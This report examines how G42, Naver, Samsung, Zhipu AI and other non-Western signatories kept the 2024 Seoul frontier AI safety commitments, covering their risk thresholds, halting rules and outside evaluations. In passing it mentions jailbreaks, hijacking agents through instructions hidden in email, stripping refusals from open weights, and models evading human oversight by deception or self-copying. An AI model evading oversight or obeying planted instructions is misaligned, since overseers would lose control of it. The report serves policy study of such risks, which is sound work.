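# How Zhipu AI, G42, Naver and other non-Western signatories kept the 2024 Seoul AI safety commitments

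## What the companies promised in Seoul, and what keeping the promise means

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made to the British and South Korean governments on 21 May 2024. Four more companies joined later. The promises concern the severe harm that the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, might do if someone misused them or if they escaped human control. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it will assess and manage those risks, before an AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

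The first sixteen companies signed on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of international meetings that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak presented the pledge's geographical spread as new. The sixteen came from six countries, according to the list in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. The four that signed later came from the United States and China.

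| Country | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| China | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | MiniMax, 01.AI |

Seven of the twenty signatories have their headquarters outside North America and Europe. Samsung makes electronics, and Naver runs South Korea's best-known search engine. G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi, where the Technology Innovation Institute does government-backed research. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI develop language models.

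### Three outcomes and eight paragraphs

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". Paragraphs I to V cover managing risk, paragraph VI covers accountability inside the company, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover openness to the outside world.

Under paragraph I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It has to consider what a model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

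Paragraph II introduces the risk threshold, the point at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless the company reduces it. Each company sets its own thresholds, checks whether a model has crossed one, and monitors how close its models are to doing so. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations where a model would pose an intolerable risk. Companies may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

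Paragraph III covers mitigations, the measures that reduce a risk. Its two examples are changing how a model behaves and securing its unreleased weights, the trained numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy. In paragraph IV, the companies promise to set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. They will keep developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

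Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model can. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds filters, tightens security around the weights and tests again. If the danger is now below the threshold, the release can go ahead. If it is still above the threshold and the company has run out of remedies, the project stops. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of such policies as an advance commitment to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold.

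The halting promise covers development as well as release, so a company that promises only to hold back a finished product has promised less than it agreed to in Seoul. Each company makes every judgement itself, including where the threshold lies and how much risk remains after mitigation.

The other paragraphs are looser. The companies promised to keep investing in their ability to do all this (V) and to assign people and resources to it (VI). They also promised to disclose publicly how they are carrying out the commitments (VII), except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, as appropriate. They promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in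 assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it (VIII).

The preamble adds a list of good practices, including red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), protection against insider threats and ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and pictures. It also allows companies to revise their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the revision and their reasons.

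The companies did not define "severe". The best guide to its meaning is the statement governments agreed the next day. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), 27 countries and the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from models that help people outside government to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed that statement. China attended the summit but is not listed as a signatory, so Zhipu had no equivalent statement from its own government in Seoul.

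### What was due before Paris

The only commitment with a deadline was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, gives that date as the deadline. The testing, security work and public reporting had no deadline.

A company that published only general principles by the deadline, leaving the thresholds for later, had an incomplete framework. Paragraph VIII refers to the safety framework "as described under I-VI", which puts the thresholds and the halting process inside the document that was due. The British government said at the time that the frameworks would set out when severe risks became intolerable, and Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) likewise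 told readers to expect details of the thresholds before the French summit.

Most signatories had to write a new safety framework to keep this promise. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga and colleagues counted only four companies worldwide with a published framework as of September 2024, and another thirteen that had promised one in Seoul.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official web page for the pledge, records the late signatories in an entry dated 7 February 2025. That was a Friday, and the Paris summit began the following Monday, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) pointed out. The text sets no later deadline for companies that joined late. It would be harsh to fault MiniMax or 01.AI for missing a deadline they had only a weekend to meet, but joining late does not excuse never publishing.

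### Five tests

Some signatories went on to publish frameworks and others did not. Five tests follow from the text, and anyone can apply them to a company's public documents:

1. The company published a safety framework, and did so by 10 February 2025.
2. The framework covers severe risks and sets thresholds for them. A list of ordinary product risks such as bias or leaked personal data is not enough, and neither is a threshold so vague that nobody could tell whether a model had crossed it.
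3. The framework sets out what happens if mitigations fail, including the possibility of halting both development and release.
4. The company reports on carrying the framework out. Publishing the document is a plan, and paragraph VII is about what the company then does.
5. Outsiders have a role, and the company explains what it is.

On the fifth test, a company that openly admitted to involving no outsiders would meet the literal terms of paragraph VIII, because of the words "if at all", but a company that said nothing on the subject would not. Paragraph VIII doesn't require a substantive outside role, such as independent testing before release, though under paragraph I companies should consider results from independent evaluators "as appropriate".

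These tests are much milder than the ones critics apply. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework got 34% and the median was 18%. The criteria included a maximum acceptable risk defined by probability and severity, a dedicated risk executive and the involvement of internal auditors. The Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), similarly complains that the frameworks of five large American developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

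Critics wish the companies had promised most of this, but no signatory agreed in Seoul to set numerical thresholds, hire an outside auditor or appoint a chief risk officer. A company can therefore keep its promise with a framework that Stelling and colleagues score very badly.

But some of the criticism does bear on the promise itself. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often rest on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition, numerical or not. That makes it hard for people to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, as the commitments require. They also found companies weakening their frameworks without clear justification, although the signatories had promised to give public reasons for changes. Paragraph VI obliges companies to assign roles and responsibilities, but not to give anyone a veto over decisions.

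### Whose models count as frontier models

The commitments apply only to frontier models, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, this covers a handful of models at any moment. A company whose best model trails the leaders could argue that it has no frontier models, so paragraphs I to VIII do not apply to it and it does not need to write a framework.

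This matters most for the smaller developers. When the pledge came out, the trade publication Tech Monitor described Naver, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu and Mistral as smaller players in the field. If trailing the leaders excuses a company from keeping the pledge, several signatures may have meant nothing from the start.

That is a good reason to doubt the literal reading. The two governments named each company, and the British government announced that the companies would "each publish safety frameworks" unless they had already done so, with no exception for those behind the leaders. The companies talked the same way. Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, spoke in the press release of "committing to rigorous safety frameworks", and Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the small American developer Inflection AI, looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France.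 A framework is also largely about models that a company has yet to build, and a developer that trails this year may catch up next year.

A company whose models are behind the frontier can also write a framework. METR, an American non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, has drafted a template for such companies, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which starts with cheap preliminary tests and has a separate set of measures for frontier models. So the more convincing reading is that every signatory had to publish a framework, but a company with weaker models could reasonably make its framework lighter. A company that thought it was exempt could at least have said so publicly.

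### Nobody to judge

The text also names no one to decide whether a company has kept its word, and it sets no penalty for breaking it. Home governments, meaning those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters, can advise on thresholds and receive confidential information, but they have no role in judging compliance. Any information Zhipu shared but preferred not to publish would therefore go to the Chinese government. Britain and South Korea, which had obtained the pledge, reserved no right to see that information.

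When the Seoul commitments were announced, three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release had reportedly not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. For Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, a journalist asked the British technology department whether more voluntary promises were enough, given those delays. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed the pledge in the government's press release but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

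A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The Seoul commitments have no comparable enforcement, and outside groups took on the work of checking whether companies kept them.

### The other Seoul pledge

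On 22 May 2024, a day after the Seoul commitments, fourteen companies announced a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge at a side event of the summit. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* lists them. Eight had also signed the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung. The other six, which included Korean companies such as Kakao and LG AI Research, had not. Cisco joined in August.

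The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), available in full in "The World and Japan" Database, is broader and much less demanding. The companies promise responsible development, support for start-ups, training for workers, AI services that leave nobody behind and internal policies for managing risk. They also recognise the Seoul commitments as one of several initiatives they should work in line with. But they set no deadline, do not commit to publishing a safety framework and promise nothing about thresholds or halting.

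The two promises are easy to confuse. On its *AI Ethics* web page, last updated in June 2026, Samsung says it joined the Business Pledge in Seoul and fulfilled it by announcing its AI Safety Framework around the time of the Paris summit. The page doesn't mention the Seoul commitments, although Samsung was one of the original sixteen signatories. Almost any responsible-AI document would satisfy the Business Pledge, but Samsung's framework also has to meet the stricter Seoul commitments, which require thresholds and an undertaking to stop.

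## The frameworks that G42, Naver and Samsung published

Three of the seven non-Western signatories published what they called an AI safety framework. Naver published its framework in June 2024, less than a month after signing in Seoul. G42 followed on 6 February 2025, four days before the deadline, and Samsung announced its framework around the time of the Paris summit. The documents have little else in common. G42 wrote about biological weapons and cyberattacks, while Samsung wrote about the AI inside consumer devices. Naver's framework was at first closer to G42's and has since become more like Samsung's.

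### G42's thresholds and safeguards

In its announcement, G42 (2025) credited METR and SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, with helping to shape the framework. The framework has two risk thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' frameworks, includes their wording.

A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, for example through detailed advice, or if it could help people design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. Evaluators could test much of the biological threshold by giving novices a model and seeing how far they get. The cyber threshold is vaguer because it doesn't define what counts as powerful or critical.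 One of the cyber thresholds set by Magic, a small American signatory, is more precise. A model crosses it by making it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure.

Neither of G42's thresholds covers loss of human control. G42 claimed in its press release that it also had thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks", and it repeated the claim later that year. But METR lists only biological and cyber threats as covered risks, and G42 calls autonomous operation and advanced manipulation potential future additions on its own summary page. The omission matters because the day after G42 signed in Seoul, its home government recognised that models that evade human oversight could pose severe risks.

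G42 attached two sets of safeguards to the thresholds. One protects a released model against misuse, including jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and the other protects its weights against theft.

| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond basic safeguards | Nothing special; G42 might release the model openly |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to get the weights |
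| 3 | The model resists sophisticated jailbreaks | The weights are safe even from concerted, state-backed attempts |
| 4 | The model resists concerted, state-backed jailbreaks | Much the same as level 3 |

Reaching either threshold appears to trigger level 2. G42 would then add a more advanced threshold to the framework, with stronger safeguards such as those of level 3. So the upper levels had no thresholds when G42 published the framework. The near-identical descriptions of security at levels 3 and 4 also suggest that G42 had not worked out the upper levels in much detail.

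If G42 cannot achieve the security level that a model needs, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. If it cannot achieve the needed level of protection against misuse, it must restrict deployment. These rules come close to the promise to halt in the Seoul commitments, but "restrict" is weaker because G42 could still release the model to a limited group. It could also keep developing a model it could not release safely, as long as the weights were secure.

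G42's testing rules suit a company that trails the leaders. It starts with inexpensive benchmark tests. If its model scores lower than another developer's model that evaluators have already found to be definitively below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is too. Otherwise it runs in-depth tests, using methods such as fine-tuning and access to software tools to bring out the model's full capabilities. It may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, which is sensible because a model trained to refuse a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Arabic.

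### What G42 did after publishing

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework, reviews the company's most capable models, investigates possible breaches and reports serious ones to the executive leadership. Its four founding members were all G42 staff: the chief responsible AI officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the general counsel. Stelling and colleagues scored G42 at 25% on having a dedicated risk executive, because the framework mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. The median company scored zero. The study came from SaferAI, which had helped G42 write the framework, so the score was not independent, although 25% does not look like favouritism.

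The main outside check was to be an annual external review. According to G42's framework, the reviewers judge whether its rules are adequate by comparing them with industry standards, but according to its press release, they make sure that G42 is complying with the rules. A compliance review is much more useful for finding out whether the company kept its word.

Eight months later, G42 published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), keeping its promise to publish such a report. It named the Seoul commitments in the report and described the committees and procedures it had set up. The governance board had become a committee that also rules on other sensitive uses of AI, and a separate review committee could stop projects in extreme cases. But G42 still wrote about the external audits in the future tense. It described its top oversight council as "ready to actively engage", although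 the framework's timetable had allowed six months for setting up governance structures.

Under that timetable, the first external review was due by February 2026. A copy of G42's *Publications* page from that month lists no audit, no separate evaluation report and no revised framework. A second annual transparency report would have been due around October 2026, but none seems to have appeared. G42 may have commissioned an audit and kept the results private.

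The framework also doesn't make clear which models it covers. Its rules refer to G42's models in general, and the board reviews the "most capable" ones. In 2025 G42 set up a repository that tracks every model it develops, but the repository is internal. The company mentions Jais, its Arabic language model, in a passage about training data, but doesn't say there whether the framework applies to it. METR placed G42 among companies that had not yet trained and deployed frontier models, so in early 2025 the framework was mostly a plan for future models. Nobody has yet seen G42 apply the halting rule to a model it wanted to release.

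### Naver's 2024 framework

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) is shorter and less technical than G42's, but it covers loss of control, which G42 left out. Naver defines this risk as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species" and distinguishes it from the effects of present-day automation. The other risk it names is misuse, such as using AI systems to make biochemical weapons. Both are close to the risks that the South Korean government recognised at the summit.

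To watch for loss of control, Naver sorts AI into three classes called hyperscale, frontier and future AI. It aims to assess frontier systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold, with training compute as a rough guide to performance. Hyperscale systems have no assessment cycle. Naver does not say which class its HyperCLOVA X models belong to, but elsewhere in the document it describes its Korean language model as hyperscale. The quarterly assessments may therefore never have applied to anything Naver had built.

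The sixfold increase determines when Naver tests again and is not a risk threshold. Naver promised to look for "signs of alarm" but did not say what would count as one or what it would do if it found one. Even with all of Naver's test results, an outsider could not tell whether a model had exceeded an acceptable level of risk.

Naver manages misuse with a matrix that classifies systems by purpose (general or special) and by need for safety guardrails (low or high). It releases a general-purpose system with a low need and monitors it afterwards. If the need is high, it withholds the system until it has added further safeguards. It releases a special-purpose system with a low need only to authorised users, and does not release one with a high need. Naver's example of a special purpose is biochemical weapons.

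This commits Naver to holding back a dangerous product, but the document does not define "high", and the rule applies only to release. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the document never requires Naver to stop developing a model.

Naver's board, or the board's risk management committee, makes the final decisions, so responsibility sits higher in the company than at G42, which uses a panel of managers. To explain how outsiders take part, Naver named two university partners and described a public contest held in April 2024, in which participants tried to get harmful answers out of language models in seven areas, including cyberattacks and discrimination. None of these outsiders checks whether Naver follows the framework, but the companies did not promise such checks in Seoul.

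### Naver moves from models to services

Naver published *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which is about services such as search and shopping, on 7 July 2026. Naver now sorts risks into nine categories by combining three groups it wants to protect (users, the wider public and the "AI service ecosystem") with three things it wants to protect for them (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). A biological attack would presumably fall under the physical safety of the public, but Naver no longer mentions biological or chemical weapons. It also does not mention loss of control.

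Under the new matrix, Naver assesses how strongly a service could affect those people, whether it operates in a "special domain" and, if not, how widely people will use it. The categories do not correspond exactly to the old ones, but what Naver promises to do has clearly changed.

| Risk level | Naver's rule in 2024 | Naver's rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |
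| Intermediate | Withhold until safer, or limit to authorised users | Put suitable safety measures in place in advance |
| Lowest | Deploy and monitor | Put safety measures in place, then respond and improve after launch |

Naver also checks whether each service meets its safety standards, but it does not say what those standards are or what happens to a service that fails. It sets no threshold at which it would stop developing a model, and it no longer rules out releasing any class of product.

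Naver gives three reasons for the change. First, it is building AI into all its services, and the same model can be harmless in one and risky in another. Second, its services now combine several models, some from other companies, and the combination can cause problems even if each model is safe by itself. Third, South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on AI, came into force on 22 January 2026. The matrix reflects this law, as its special domain consists of the areas in which companies use "high-impact AI" as the Act defines it. In 2024 Naver's example for its strictest procedure was a weapon, but the procedure is now based on this legal category.

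Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy work, made a similar case at a forum in Seoul, according to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026). Song said the challenge had grown from making a single model safe to running services that combine many models for tens of millions of people. Naver had already used its new review process on AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June, from design to launch.

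These are good reasons to add rules about services, but they don't justify dropping the rules about models. Naver still develops its own models, and reviewing a service is a poor substitute for finding out what a model can do before anyone builds a product on it. The timing is also awkward, because in the same document Naver describes its move into agents, AI systems that reason and act on a user's behalf, which makes human control more pressing than it was in 2024.

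It is unclear whether the 2024 rules still apply. Naver does not say in version 2.0 that it has withdrawn them. It has kept the old document online and edited it to name the AI Safety Center, which Naver founded in March 2026, as the document's manager. But Naver now calls the old framework a "Beta", and people normally expect a version 2.0 to replace what came before. Naver also writes that it based the new categories on the misuse risks in the old framework, but it does not mention the other half of that framework.

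Version 2.0 seems more likely to have replaced the 2024 framework than to supplement it. If so, Naver has abandoned its quarterly assessments and its rule against releasing the most dangerous systems. The Seoul commitments require signatories to publish their reasons for a revision. Naver published its reasons for turning to services, but not for leaving out loss of control. If both documents are in force, Naver could confirm this on its website.

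Naver's reporting and outside contacts have improved, at least by its own account. It says it regularly publishes its safety work, for example in a Safety Progress Report, and takes advice from independent experts on evaluations and important decisions. It also works with South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

### Samsung's five pages

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is about on-device AI, which runs on the customer's phone or appliance. Samsung checks the quality and privacy of its data, keeps records of its models and tests each model against public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability. A red team attacks the model in an isolated environment. If the red team finds a weakness, the developers consider remedies such as retraining the model or choosing a safer one, and the red team plans another round of testing.

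These are sensible product safety measures, but Samsung's five-page framework contains nothing about weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. It sets no threshold for any risk, gives no condition under which Samsung would halt a release or a project, and describes no role for outsiders.

Samsung has added a little since then. Its web page *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, updated in June 2026, lists misuse and "dangerous information" among the risks Samsung evaluates, and describes a governance council that reports important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive. The page does not define "dangerous information" or set a limit for it. Samsung's claim there to have fulfilled the Seoul AI Business Pledge is fair, but it does not establish whether the framework meets the Seoul commitments.

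Samsung could argue that it has no frontier models, since a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to be one. On that view, it has no severe risks to manage, and the commitments require only a framework that covers toxicity and bias.

This defence has some merit, since it would be unreasonable to expect Samsung to spend months testing whether a photo editor can design a virus. But on the more convincing reading of the pledge, every signatory owed a framework on severe risks, even if a light one, and Samsung does not claim an exemption in the framework or on the web page. The framework also gives Samsung no way to check whether the defence is true. Toxicity and truthfulness scores do not measure whether a model can help with a biological weapon, so Samsung could build or adopt a much more capable model without its own process prompting anyone to check.

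G42 was in a similar position and chose the inexpensive approach of comparing its models with others that evaluators had already cleared and saving thorough tests for those that score higher. Samsung already tests its models against reference models. To do the same, it would need to add a few benchmarks on biology and cyberattacks and a rule about what happens if a model scores too high on them.

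Judged by what the companies promised in Seoul, the documents compare as follows.

| Promise | G42 | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework by 10 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Later revision | Published around then, but not about severe risks |
| Thresholds for severe risks | Yes, for biological and cyber threats | Names severe risks, no clear thresholds | No | No |
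| Halting both release and development | Mostly | Release only | No | No |
| Public reporting | One report, no published audit | No regular reports promised | Regular reports, according to Naver | A general web page |
| Explaining the role of outsiders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the framework |

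## Zhipu AI and the other signatories without a published framework

By the summer of 2026 Zhipu probably had the most capable models of the seven non-Western signatories, but it had no safety framework. Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit, although the organisers had approached others. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight developers and included frameworks from five American companies but none from Zhipu. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Zhipu had published no framework for GLM-5.2, then its latest large model, and had not answered questions from TechCrunch.

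Zhipu has not published its own framework, but it did safety work in 2026 and in November co-wrote a framework for open-weight models in general. How much this makes up for the lack of its own framework depends on what the work consisted of.

### What outsiders found in GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. A month later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the source of the percentage scores below.

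| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

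CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall it was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and its cyber skills matched those of a Claude model from four months earlier. Zhipu can hardly argue that severe risks do not concern it when it is only a few months behind the leaders, even if a literal reading of the Seoul definition of a frontier model might just exclude GLM-5.2.

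The findings on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits without openly malicious framing, so an attacker might get help by leaving out the motive. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether those answers were accurate, so the result does not show how useful they would have been.

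GLM-5.2 did better when CAISI tested whether outsiders could hijack it while it worked as an agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded, and it withstood automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models.

SaferAI's evaluation, which The Next Web described in August, was less favourable. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. The cyber results are compatible with CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks resembled the exploit-building tasks more than the openly criminal requests.

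The comparison with American models is a little unfair to Zhipu. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with their developers' extra filters in place. Zhipu's hosted service may block more than the bare model does. But someone planning an attack can download the bare model and remove its refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that training a model to refuse is often easy to undo with access to the weights, and that developers cannot monitor or ban the users of a model that runs on other people's machines.

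CAISI also looked for Zhipu's own results on cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards, and found that the company had reported none. Zhipu may have run such tests privately, but in Seoul it promised to be publicly transparent about how it was carrying out the commitments. For GLM-5.2, the public learned about these subjects from a foreign government rather than from Zhipu.

### The GLM-5.3 delay

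Zhipu handled its next model, GLM-5.3, differently. On 14 August 2026, it announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners would get access first, in controlled environments.

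Zhipu's own tests justified the caution. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of the best American models. Its ExploitBench score rose to 54.4%, from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, although the leading American models scored above 76%. Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it had not intended for the model to get so much better at exploiting them, which is the kind of surprise that risk thresholds are meant for.

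Zhipu said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, said Zhipu was, as far as the researcher knew, the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights.

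The delay fits the Seoul promise to assess risks before release. With it, Zhipu also partly passes two of the five tests. It publicly explained why it was waiting and published the worrying scores, which counts as reporting. It also gave outsiders a role and described that role in rough terms. To pass the reporting test fully, Zhipu would need to publish what the two weeks of testing found and what it changed in response.

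But a delay is no substitute for a framework, thresholds or a rule on halting. Zhipu gave the model's scores without saying what score would have kept the weights private. It also announced the length of the delay at the start, and three days before the planned release, Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) still gave that Friday as the date. Zhipu could have extended the wait if its partners had found something alarming, but nobody outside the company knew what would have counted as alarming or whether Zhipu was prepared to cancel the release.

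While Zhipu was still withholding the main model's weights, it released those of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, under a permissive licence. Flash may have been weak enough at hacking to need no delay, but outsiders couldn't check because Zhipu had not published a threshold.

Once the model's weights could be downloaded, anyone running them could also leave out some of the new protections, because screening and monitoring work on Zhipu's servers. According to Axios, Zhipu acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model after release.

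### The framework Zhipu co-wrote

In November 2026, 21 months after the Seoul deadline, Zhipu and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which looks much more like what Zhipu had promised. It adapts an existing framework from Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory to models that anyone can download. Three of the eight contributors work for Zhipu.

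They adopt that framework's "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings). The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Developers then sort each model into one of three zones. They can release green-zone models openly. They restrict access to yellow-zone models or release them in stages, and they suspend the release of red-zone models until they have re-evaluated them.

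The most useful part is about where to set the risk threshold. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can evaluate it with all the filters running. The developer of an open-weight model has to assume that a skilled team will remove the safeguards and train the model further. Tse and colleagues therefore want it to measure what such a team could make the model do. A capability that is acceptable behind a filter may be too dangerous to release for download. Most of the frameworks that Western companies wrote for closed models did not have to address this problem in such depth.

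If Zhipu had adopted this document as its own policy, it would come close to passing the test on thresholds, though late. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" that weighs the model's capabilities, its likely users and the setting against society's ability to absorb the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable one year and unacceptable the next, which is sensible but hard for an outsider to check. Their halting rule is also weaker than Seoul's. They mention restrictions on development for red-zone models in general, but their specific instructions for open-weight models only suspend release.

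The larger problem is that Zhipu has not promised to follow any of the document's recommendations to developers. Nor does Zhipu commit in the document to applying them to its next model or specify who in the company would decide. Under the Seoul commitments, a safety framework is a company's commitment about its own conduct. Zhipu could close most of this gap by publishing a page that adopts the recommendations and names the people responsible.

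Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. They write that Zhipu published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but they cite the company's post of 14 August, which was published before the two weeks began. They also write that testing how dangerous an open-weight model becomes after hostile retraining is a necessary step, but they report no such results for GLM-5.3.

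### The Chinese commitments as a defence

Zhipu can point to its good work, but its better defence is that it made similar promises in China, to institutions with far more power over it than the British or South Korean government has. In December 2024, it was one of 17 companies that signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, two months before they joined the Seoul commitments.

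These promises carry some weight in China. Singer explains that the Chinese industry ministry guides the alliance and that the effort was led by the ministry's own think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). An earlier pledge from the same alliance contributed to Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a Chinese company has reason to expect similar legal requirements to follow such a pledge.

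In July 2025 CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI safety institutions, published an expanded version of the text as the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. It adds commitments to international cooperation and to guarding against misuse of AI in high-risk settings. CAICT also said it would work with the signatories, through disclosure and testing, to carry out the commitments. The Seoul text doesn't assign this follow-up role to anyone.

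| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments, 2024 | Expanded version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | For severe risks, with an explanation and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines that each company sets | The same, plus more assessment of misuse in frontier fields |
| Halting | Development and release | Nothing | Nothing |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Safety measures and models' limitations, with no deadline | The same |
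| Open-weight models | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures | The same |

The Chinese texts are stronger than the Seoul commitments on data security and open-weight models, which matter a great deal for a company like Zhipu. But they leave out most of what made the Seoul commitments demanding. A "baseline" could work like a threshold, but the signatories did not promise to publish it, tie it to severe risks or stop if a model crossed it. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

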